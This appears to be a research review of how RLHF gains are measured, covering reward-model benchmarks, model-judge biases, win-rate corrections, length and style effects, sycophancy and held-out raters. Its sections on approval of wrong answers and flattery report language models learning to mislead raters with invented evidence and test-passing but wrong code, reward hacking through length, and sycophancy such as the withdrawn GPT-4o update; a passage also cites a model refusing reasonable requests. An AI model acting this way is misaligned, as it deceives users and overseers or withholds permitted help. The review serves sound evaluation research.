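RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them real requests that had not appeared in other tests. Guessing scores 25% when one of four answers is right. The best reward model at publication averaged 84.1% overall but scored only 66.3% on prompts with precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Questions in one set, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above any wrong answer.

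In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether a high score for a reward model predicts a better language model after RLHF. They used each of nine reward models to pick preferred answers to the same 8,000 prompts. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of choices with DPO and put the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where they collected 12,190 human votes.

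| Reward model used in training | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1,216 | 1,206–1,226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1,209 | 1,199–1,219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1,204 | 1,194–1,212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1,200 | 1,191–1,209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1,189 | 1,181–1,198 |
| None (the starting model) | 1,178 | 1,168–1,187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1,176 | 1,166–1,185 |
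| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1,173 | 1,163–1,182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1,173 | 1,163–1,182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1,172 | 1,163–1,180 |

Only four of the nine reward models produced a clear gain. The best result, 38 points above the starting model, corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. Four others left the model slightly below its starting score, though by less than the margins of error. All nine were popular and did well on RewardBench, so a good benchmark score did not guarantee that people would notice any improvement.

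Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because the researchers had selected models with high scores, and comparing only the top performers on a test usually hides much of what the test can predict.

Accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena was the best predictor, and the researchers report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the final human ratings. But the correlation is based on nine models, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures and highlighted the ones that worked best, which tends to inflate the figure.

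Malik and colleagues found that how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts the language model's performance depends on how the developer uses the reward model. In best-of-n sampling with 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding. For reinforcement learning with PPO, they tested 17 reward models. Weak ones gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all raised the language model's average score from 54.1 to about 60.

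Some high-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO training. The researchers traced this to mismatches between the reward model and the language model. Performance dropped sharply if the two came from different starting models, and also dropped if their training prompts came from different sources. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the finished model.

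More recent experiments also show that a reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well it trains a language model. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily when each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. One of the resulting models kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, while the other's performance collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better Arena Hard score, and that the reward model's resistance to exploitation by the language model mattered more.

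The choice of correlation measure can make a benchmark look better or worse. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models fit individual users' preferences. It scores 0.93 at predicting PPO results on a measure that gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. Its ordinary rank correlation with the same results is only 0.37, still higher than that of the two benchmarks it was compared with.

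A developer can reasonably use these benchmarks to rule out weak reward models. Choosing among the good ones still requires training a language model with each and asking people to compare the results.

### How a model judge works

A developer who uses a model judge first writes a prompt containing the user's request, the two answers without the names of the models that wrote them, and the criteria for choosing. The judge may write an explanation before it gives a verdict. The developer then repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order and combines the two verdicts.

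A developer can have the judge compare the same two answers twice, swapping their order the second time. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a procedure that counts a win only when both verdicts agree. If the verdict changes with the order, the developer can call it a tie. Lee and colleagues instead averaged the two results.

Suppose a judge picks the second answer regardless of quality in 40% of comparisons and judges the rest on their merits. Two equally good models should each win 50% of the time. If the developer always puts the new model's answer second, the new model will win 70% of the time, which is the 40% decided by position plus half of the remaining 60%. Running every comparison in both orders brings its win rate back to 50%.

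Developers adopted model judges after early tests with GPT-4, which agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) restates this result from the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench. AlpacaEval and Arena Hard then made automatic judging routine, turning a judge's choices into a single score for each model.

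Judges did less well on the Chatbot Arena votes in Frick and colleagues' benchmark. On the hard prompts, the most accurate entry was a group of judges, which matched 68.6% of votes, while GPT-4o alone matched 67.7%. The benchmark leaves out ties, but many of the comparisons are probably still close because it uses single votes from the public and answers from 20 strong models.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affected how often it agreed with the votes. GPT-4o mini matched 66.5% of votes with the Arena Hard instructions and 62.8% with those from AlpacaEval. Another researcher therefore needs the judge's instructions as well as its name to reproduce a win rate.

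A judge can be wrong about many individual answers and still rank models much as people do, because errors that favour neither model largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. The group of judges had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking of the 20 models. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, had a correlation of 0.95 even though it matched only 56.6% of votes.

Those errors matter more in training, where the language model learns from the scores of individual answers. The same Skywork reward model produced no gain in the DPO experiment. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of the benchmark, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for evaluation. But a judge with a high rank correlation across 20 different models may still miss a small gain between two versions of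 one model, which is harder to detect.

### Position bias and self-preference

Position bias varies greatly between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports results for three judges that compared summaries in both orders. The table covers only the cases in which the order affected the verdict.

| Judge | Cases affected by order | Chose first answer both times | Chose second answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
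| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 27% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 329 | 8% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 0.1% | 87% |

All three judges leaned towards the second answer, although earlier research had often found that judges favour the first. So a developer can't assume the bias runs in a particular direction and subtract a fixed correction. The bias also varies with the task and with how close the two answers are, according to research that *DIAL* (2026) reviews.

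*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that sensitivity to answer order accounts for a gap of 8 to 24 percentage points in general-purpose models' accuracy at predicting programmers' preferences, and a gap of 10 to 45 points for models specially trained as judges. Reward models had no such gap because they score each answer separately, but they were less accurate overall.

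Judges may also favour answers from their own model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight models that both answered medical questions and judged the answers. Every judge favoured its own answers, including judges whose answers ranked among the worst. The quality and position of the answers did not explain this, nor did being told which model had written them.

The control for quality matters because a judge that prefers its own model's answers may be right. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research showing that simple comparisons do not separate accurate judgment from bias. It also cites evidence that judges favour other models from the same family, so using a different version from the same developer may not remove the bias.

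Self-preference does little harm when both answers come from the same model. In the *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote and judged all the answers, so any bias toward its own style did not favor either side. This reasoning only partly applies to RLHF, because training changes one of the two models being compared. If the judge or a closely related model also supplied the training feedback, training has pushed the model toward answers that judge rates highly. The developer should then use an unrelated judge, and preferably human raters as well.

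Adding model judges won't remove a bias that they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found in personality testing that judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while people's ratings of the same behaviour did not. Reversing the order of answers or averaging several judges would not have revealed this bias, and high agreement among the judges would have been falsely reassuring.

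### Correcting a win rate for judge errors

A developer who knows how often a judge makes mistakes can correct the win rate with a simple formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and it works the same way for comparisons without ties.

Let $\theta$ be the share of comparisons in which people prefer the new model's answer. When they do, the judge agrees with probability $q_1$. When people prefer the old model's answer, the judge agrees with probability $q_0$, and so wrongly picks the new model with probability $1-q_0$. The win rate that the judge reports, $p$, combines its correct and incorrect votes for the new model:

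$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time when the new model is better and 70% of the time when it is worse. If the new model is better in a fraction $\theta$ of comparisons, the judge prefers it in a fraction $p = 0.3 + 0.5\theta$. Correcting for the judge's errors therefore changes the results considerably.

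| Win rate reported by the judge | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0% |
| 55% | 50% |
| 65% | 70% |
| 80% | 100% |

A reported 55% means there was no gain, although it looks like a small one, and a reported 65% understates the true 70%. This judge's mistakes compress the whole range, so apart from sampling error it can't report less than 30% or more than 80%. If $q_0 + q_1 = 1$, the judge is no better than guessing and no correction is possible.

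The correction also increases the margin of error. In this example the margin doubles, so detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 3,100 automatically judged comparisons instead of the 780 needed with human choices. This may be acceptable because automatic judgments are cheap.

The bigger difficulty is that the developer has to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from human judgments. Suppose people judge 200 comparisons and prefer each model in 100 of them. Even with unlimited automatic judgments, errors in the two estimates would leave a margin of about 12 points around a corrected win rate of 50%. If those 200 comparisons are a fair sample of the evaluation, the developer could get a margin of only 7 points by ignoring the judge and using the human choices alone.

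The formula is more useful if a developer can estimate the error rates once, from a large human sample, and reuse them in many later evaluations. This works only if the rates stay the same, and with RLHF they may not. Anthropic's falling reward-model accuracy suggests that a trained model's answers may become harder to tell apart from the baseline's as the model improves. A judge related to one of the models may make more mistakes in that model's favour. New kinds of prompts can also change the error rates, and a model trained against the judge may have learned to give answers that the judge wrongly prefers.

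*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers justify any decision to use the same error rates for different models. It warns that when two models are nearly equal, even a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

In the example above, suppose the trained model has learned a confident tone that the judge favors, and $q_0$ falls from 70% to 65%. If people have no overall preference between the two models, the judge's verdicts will give the trained model a win rate of 57.5%. A developer who still uses the old error rates will correct this to 55% and report a false gain. More automatic judgments would only narrow the interval around the wrong number, so the developer needs new human comparisons that include the trained model's own answers.

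## Ruling out length, style and flattery

People can prefer an answer because it is longer, looks tidier, sounds more certain or agrees with what they already think, even when it is no more useful than the alternative. RLHF rewards whatever raters choose, so it can make all of these traits more common. To find out how much the traits contribute to a gain, researchers compare answers of similar length and layout, check answers against known facts, or measure what people achieve with the model's help.

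### Length

In the 2020 summarisation study, the RLHF models learned to write longer summaries than the Reddit posters had. The limit was 48 tokens (words or parts of words), but even within it a longer summary could cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect of length by adding it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \lambda\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

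Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $\lambda$ measures how much raters favour extra length. If $\lambda$ were 1, a summary 25% longer than an equally good one would win about 56% of the time. The researchers estimated the strengths and $\lambda$ from the raters' choices, then set the last term to zero, as if both summaries were the same length.

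Correcting for summary length lowered the RLHF models' win rates against the posters' summaries by about 5 percentage points, leaving the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size, but the RLHF model still beat the supervised one at every summary length.

Length mattered more in the study's comparison of news summaries. The first three sentences of an article scored 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the reference summary, but they were about 50% longer. Adjusting for length lowered their score to 5.68, so length accounted for about four-fifths of their advantage.

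Length also affected the reward model differently from the raters. The researchers had people edit summaries to improve them, then asked other people to compare the versions. When an edit made the summary longer, raters preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 89.2% of the time. When an edit made the summary shorter, raters preferred the edited version 76.2% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66.0% of the time. Training against this reward model would reward useful cuts too little.

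*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect of length in three other datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations with machine-generated preferences. The researchers ran RLHF on 7-billion-parameter Llama models, grouped the answers by length, and compared rewards before and after training within each group.

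They also repeated the training without a learned reward model. The replacement scored only length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

An answer $y$ of the target length $L$ scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5, whatever either of them says.

| Data | Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate after ordinary RLHF | Win rate after length-only training |
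|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward that did not depend on content did about as well as one learned from preferences, as measured by win rates against the supervised model.

The model judges that chose the winners may be biased towards long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also took the longest of eight answers from the supervised model. On WebGPT, these answers were longer than those from length-only training (141 tokens against 118), yet they won only 48% of comparisons with the supervised model's ordinary answers. Length-only training must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

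The researchers traced the reliance on length mainly to the reward models. The longer answer was preferred only slightly more than half the time, but on WebGPT the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. When they balanced the training data by length, the correlation disappeared and the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned little from those comparisons except length.

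Some of the extra length was easy to remove. Rescaling the rewards during training cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still preferred the model with shorter answers 49% of the time. But no single remedy worked on all three datasets. The models were small and were trained on public data in 2023, so the shares in the table can't be applied to a current model. But they show that a win rate of 58% or 63% alone doesn't establish whether a model has learned what people prefer or has just learned to write more.

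### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval uses a model judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted this formula to the judge's choices:

$$P(y_m \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \lambda\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\delta_x\right)$$

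The subscripts $m$ and $b$ stand for the model under test and the baseline. The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in strength between them. The second is the effect of length, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The third accounts for the difficulty $\delta_x$ of each instruction, which may affect the two models differently. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

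Because $\tanh$ levels off, each increase in length counts for less than the last. With $\lambda = 1$, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win 68% of the time, and an answer two standard deviations longer would win 72%.

To test the correction, the researchers told models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Instruction about length | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
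|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Give detail | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Be concise | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | None | 15.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | Give detail | 24.4% | 30.3% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt gave GPT-4 Turbo a 64.3% win rate against itself, which is higher than some RLHF runs achieve over a supervised model. The correction removed nearly all of that advantage. It worked less well for the concise version, which still lost eight points. Some of that loss may be real, because a very short answer can leave out something the user needs.

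The correction also changed the leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus wrote answers about a third shorter than the baseline's, and its win rate rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. An open model from Snorkel, trained with DPO, wrote answers about 28% longer than the baseline's, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The largest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers, since many used AlpacaEval to guide their work.

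After the correction, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.07$). Arena voters also favour long answers, so closer agreement with them doesn't show that the corrected figure measures usefulness.

A developer can still manipulate a length-controlled win rate. If a model gives complete answers only where it does well and cuts the rest to a few characters, the formula can treat its failures as an effect of length. In one test, this raised GPT-4's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. The researchers reduced the figure to 12.2% by restricting how much the length term could explain. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

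The same paper proposes stating the desired length in the prompt. If the owner of the cat and the new dog asks for at most 100 words, both models have the same target, and a longer answer fails to follow instructions. This avoids guessing what raters would have thought of answers nobody wrote. But it measures performance on requests with a stated limit, which most ordinary requests don't have.

### Layout and tone

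Chatbot Arena made a similar correction to its human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: answer length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the researchers divided the difference between the two answers by their total. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

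| Feature | Effect when all four are included | Effect when length is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

Each effect is measured per unit of the normalised feature, on the same scale as a reward model's scores. One more unit of length would raise a 50% win rate to 56%, while one more unit of lists would raise it to about 51%. The estimated effect of lists is more than three times as large when length is left out of the analysis, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

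After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. The top model stayed first. Style therefore explained much of the order in the middle of the table, but not why the best model was ahead.

Both style and a competitor's refusals contributed to GPT-4o mini's high rank. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that Claude refused too many requests. Refusing a reasonable request is a real failure, and a correction for layout can't distinguish refusals from other differences in quality.

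Arena later added emojis and tone to its correction, using a language model to label each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask the model to make fun of them. After this correction, Grok 3 and Meta's special version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

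Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes how the data company's leaderboard, launched in 2025, corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting. By October 2026, the style-controlled ranking was the default view of Arena's text leaderboard, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

All these corrections rely on existing votes rather than an experiment. LMSYS gives the example of a model that reasons through a problem step by step, which may write more and also be right more often. It acknowledges that its method can't separate the two effects. If better answers tend to be longer for reasons the formula leaves out, the correction will attribute some of the effect of their quality to length and underrate the model that wrote them.

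### Approval of wrong answers

A rater may not notice that an answer is wrong, or may not check. For instance, Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred some replies with broken links, which they could have discovered by clicking. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji used a language model to write deliberately flawed answers and found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more leniently than answers that were short or had bad grammar.

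To see how this can produce a false gain, suppose a model's answers are right with probability $c$. Raters approve right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. The approval rate is then

$$A = ct + (1-c)f$$

If 60% of answers are right, and raters approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the approval rate is 64%. If training makes wrong answers more persuasive, so that raters approve 60% of them, approval rises to 72% even though the model is no more accurate. To detect this, a researcher needs questions with known answers and has to report $c$ and $f$ as well as $A$.

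Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) designed such a test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. For reading questions, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

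The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because it resembled how the students checked programs in a pilot study, but this part of the experiment was not strictly RLHF.

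| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' errors before and after | Approval of wrong answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it missed. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time after training.

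Raters said that the trained reading model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments more consistent. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its code was clear enough for raters to find the mistake.

The raters seemed to try at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions for both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so raters could not have checked everything in the reading task. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time. With more time, they might have caught many of the errors.

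Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. One failed replication doesn't settle whether the other experiments' results are correct, but the figures in the table are now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

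To check their method, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being right instead of for seeming right. Its accuracy improved and it misled raters far less often. This suggests that the reward caused much of the difference, though the bugs may still have made a flawed reward easier to exploit than it would normally be. Measuring approval and accuracy separately would reveal the effect in another model, whatever its size.

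### Flattery

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If the pet owner says it seems best to feed the cat and dog side by side from the first day, a sycophantic model will agree. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants. In existing preference data, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimising against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful.

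A preference for agreement needn't be a fault in the data, however, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They used a model to judge whether the user's claim was valid, then to place each answer on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit endorsement. On a sample of 299 answers, the model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched the majority judgment of three researchers 92% of the time.

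The team, at Meta, applied this to Anthropic's 2022 data, Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters from five countries.

| Data | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, partly because ties were the most common result. Leaving ties out makes it look stronger. Without them, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. RLHF could learn from a 59% tendency, as it does from other modest preferences. But these figures don't control for quality, so the more agreeable answer may have been better in other ways.

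The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. But when users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the preferred answer on Chatbot Arena was much more likely to be the more agreeable one. The difference was 23.4 percentage points, compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters usually judge replies to their own messages, which may explain why they are harder on replies that contradict them.

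The researchers therefore reject the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people like agreement. They think a reward model may still overgeneralize. If most users in the data are right, agreeing with them will usually earn a high score, and the reward model may keep rewarding agreement when a user is wrong.

An automatic judge's instructions can have a similar effect. The researchers picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with judges told to emphasise or suppress them. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with judges that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so the result shows a risk from badly chosen criteria rather than a typical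 effect of model judges.

The largest effect came after training, when placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Tests of trained models usually leave out such profiles, so they would miss this increase.

Flattery can pass the usual tests, as an OpenAI update showed in April 2025. The company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The update had done well in automatic evaluations and small user trials. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy.

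Users may not recognise the harm even afterwards. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. If repairing the relationship was in their interest, asking them which model was more helpful would have favoured the one that gave them worse advice.

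Sycophancy is easier to isolate than good style because a researcher can change only the user's opinion. The owner might favour a slow introduction in one version of the cat-and-dog request and feeding the animals together in another. The facts are the same in both, so the advice should be too. If RLHF makes the model's advice follow the owner's opinion more closely, part of any gain in preference may come from flattery. Raters who don't know the owner's opinion could then judge the advice alone.

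### Preference and task success

The most direct test is whether people do better with the trained model. In RealHumanEval, a 2024 study, 243 programmers solved coding problems with help from various language models. Models with higher benchmark scores generally made programmers more productive, but the gains were not proportional to the differences in scores. The programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance, so asking which assistant they liked best would have been a poor way to find out which one helped them most.

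Model judges have a similar problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports no correlation between judges' preferences and more concrete measures of whether preference training has improved a model. The many training methods reported as successful on the basis of judges' choices may therefore have improved something else.

Neither result isolates the effect of RLHF. To do that, a researcher would randomly assign people to the model from just before or just after RLHF, give everyone the same tasks, and record how well they did and what they thought of the model.

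Such a study needs about 1,470 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% with the earlier model to 65% with the later one. Detecting a 55% win rate with the same probability takes only about 780 comparisons, and one rater can make dozens of those in a day. Cost is probably a large part of why developers report preferences so much more often than outcomes.

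Task success can also be too narrow a measure. A programmer may like an assistant because it explains its code or makes the work less tiring, and a single timed exercise would not measure the benefit of learning from those explanations. For some requests, such as a bedtime story, the only outcome to measure is whether people enjoyed the result.

### Style as part of help

All the corrections for length and layout can remove something of value. A numbered list makes instructions easier to follow, and a longer summary can contain a fact the reader needs. If RLHF teaches a model to add the advice about giving each animal a safe place, its answer to the pet owner will be longer and better. Comparing it with the old answer at equal length could then understate the improvement.

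Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be a legitimate aim because longer answers may be more informative. Dubois and colleagues likewise describe equal length as a simplifying assumption. Friendliness may be useful too, if it encourages someone to keep asking questions about a difficult subject. On this view, the ordinary win rate should include style, and a win rate corrected for style measures something no user asked about.

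The opposing view is that people reward the appearance of help. The length-only experiment and GPT-4 Turbo's 64.3% win rate against itself support this view, but the judges in both cases were models rather than people. The Arena votes show that people also favour longer answers, but not whether the extra length helped them.

An experiment on rewritten answers could separate the two views. A researcher would write several versions of one answer, all with the same facts, such as a plain paragraph, a numbered list and a padded version twice as long. Raters would compare them without knowing their origin. Since the content is fixed, any preference would be for the presentation. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting for this reason.

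A second group would then use the answers. Pet owners could each read one version and, a few days later, describe how they would introduce the animals. If those who read the list remembered more of the steps, the list was a real improvement and the win rate should include its effect. If raters preferred the padded version but its readers remembered no more, the length-controlled figure would be closer to the real improvement from training. The result could differ between tasks, since padding that wastes a programmer's time may do no harm in a casual conversation.

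## Testing whether the gain holds for other raters

A model that passes the checks for length and flattery may still appeal mainly to the people whose choices trained it. If they also judge the finished model, a high win rate may only show that training fitted it to their preferences.

To test whether the gain holds for other raters, a researcher stops training the model and recruits raters who supplied none of the training data. The new raters and the original ones judge the same pairs of answers. Apart from chance, any difference between the two win rates comes from the raters. The researcher also chooses groups of raters in advance, such as older and younger people, and reports a win rate for each, because anyone who looks through enough groups afterwards will find one that stands out by chance.

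The number of raters matters as well as the number of judgments, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.05, 1,000 judgments from 10 raters contain about as much information as 168 independent ones, while 1,000 from 200 raters contain about as much as 833. Detecting a difference between win rates of 75% and 70% in two groups of raters, with 80% power, requires about 1,250 independent comparisons from each group.

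### InstructGPT's two experiments

In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did. The researchers concluded that InstructGPT had not simply overfitted to its training raters, though they called the experiment preliminary.

They also tested whether reward models could predict the choices of new people. They split their raters into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the left-out raters' choices with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for the raters they were trained on. Guessing would score 50%, so the reward models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing. The 2.8-point drop is too large to attribute to chance, which suggests that the models had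 learned some preferences specific to their own raters.

Overoptimisation could turn this small loss of accuracy into a larger one after RLHF. The held-out raters can help detect the larger loss because they judge the finished model.

Neither experiment tested raters who were very different from the original ones, however. The held-out raters came from the same vendors, although they hadn't taken the screening test. All the raters in the five-group experiment had passed that test, which partly measured agreement with the researchers. There were only about 40 of them, roughly eight per group, and most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

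The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of particular raters, researchers and customers, and they don't claim these are the right people to ask.

### The 2019 mismatch

An earlier OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), shows how a model can satisfy its raters without doing what the researchers wanted. The researchers used RLHF to train GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to summarise. They collected 60,000 human judgments, in each of which a rater chose the best of four summaries.

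The trained models became "smart copiers" that copied whole sentences from the text but skipped irrelevant material at the start. Raters significantly preferred these summaries to those of supervised models and to human-written ones, but not to the first three sentences of the text.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Some raters may also have judged accuracy quickly by checking for copied sentences. According to the 2020 summarisation study, the researchers thought these summaries were fairly poor.

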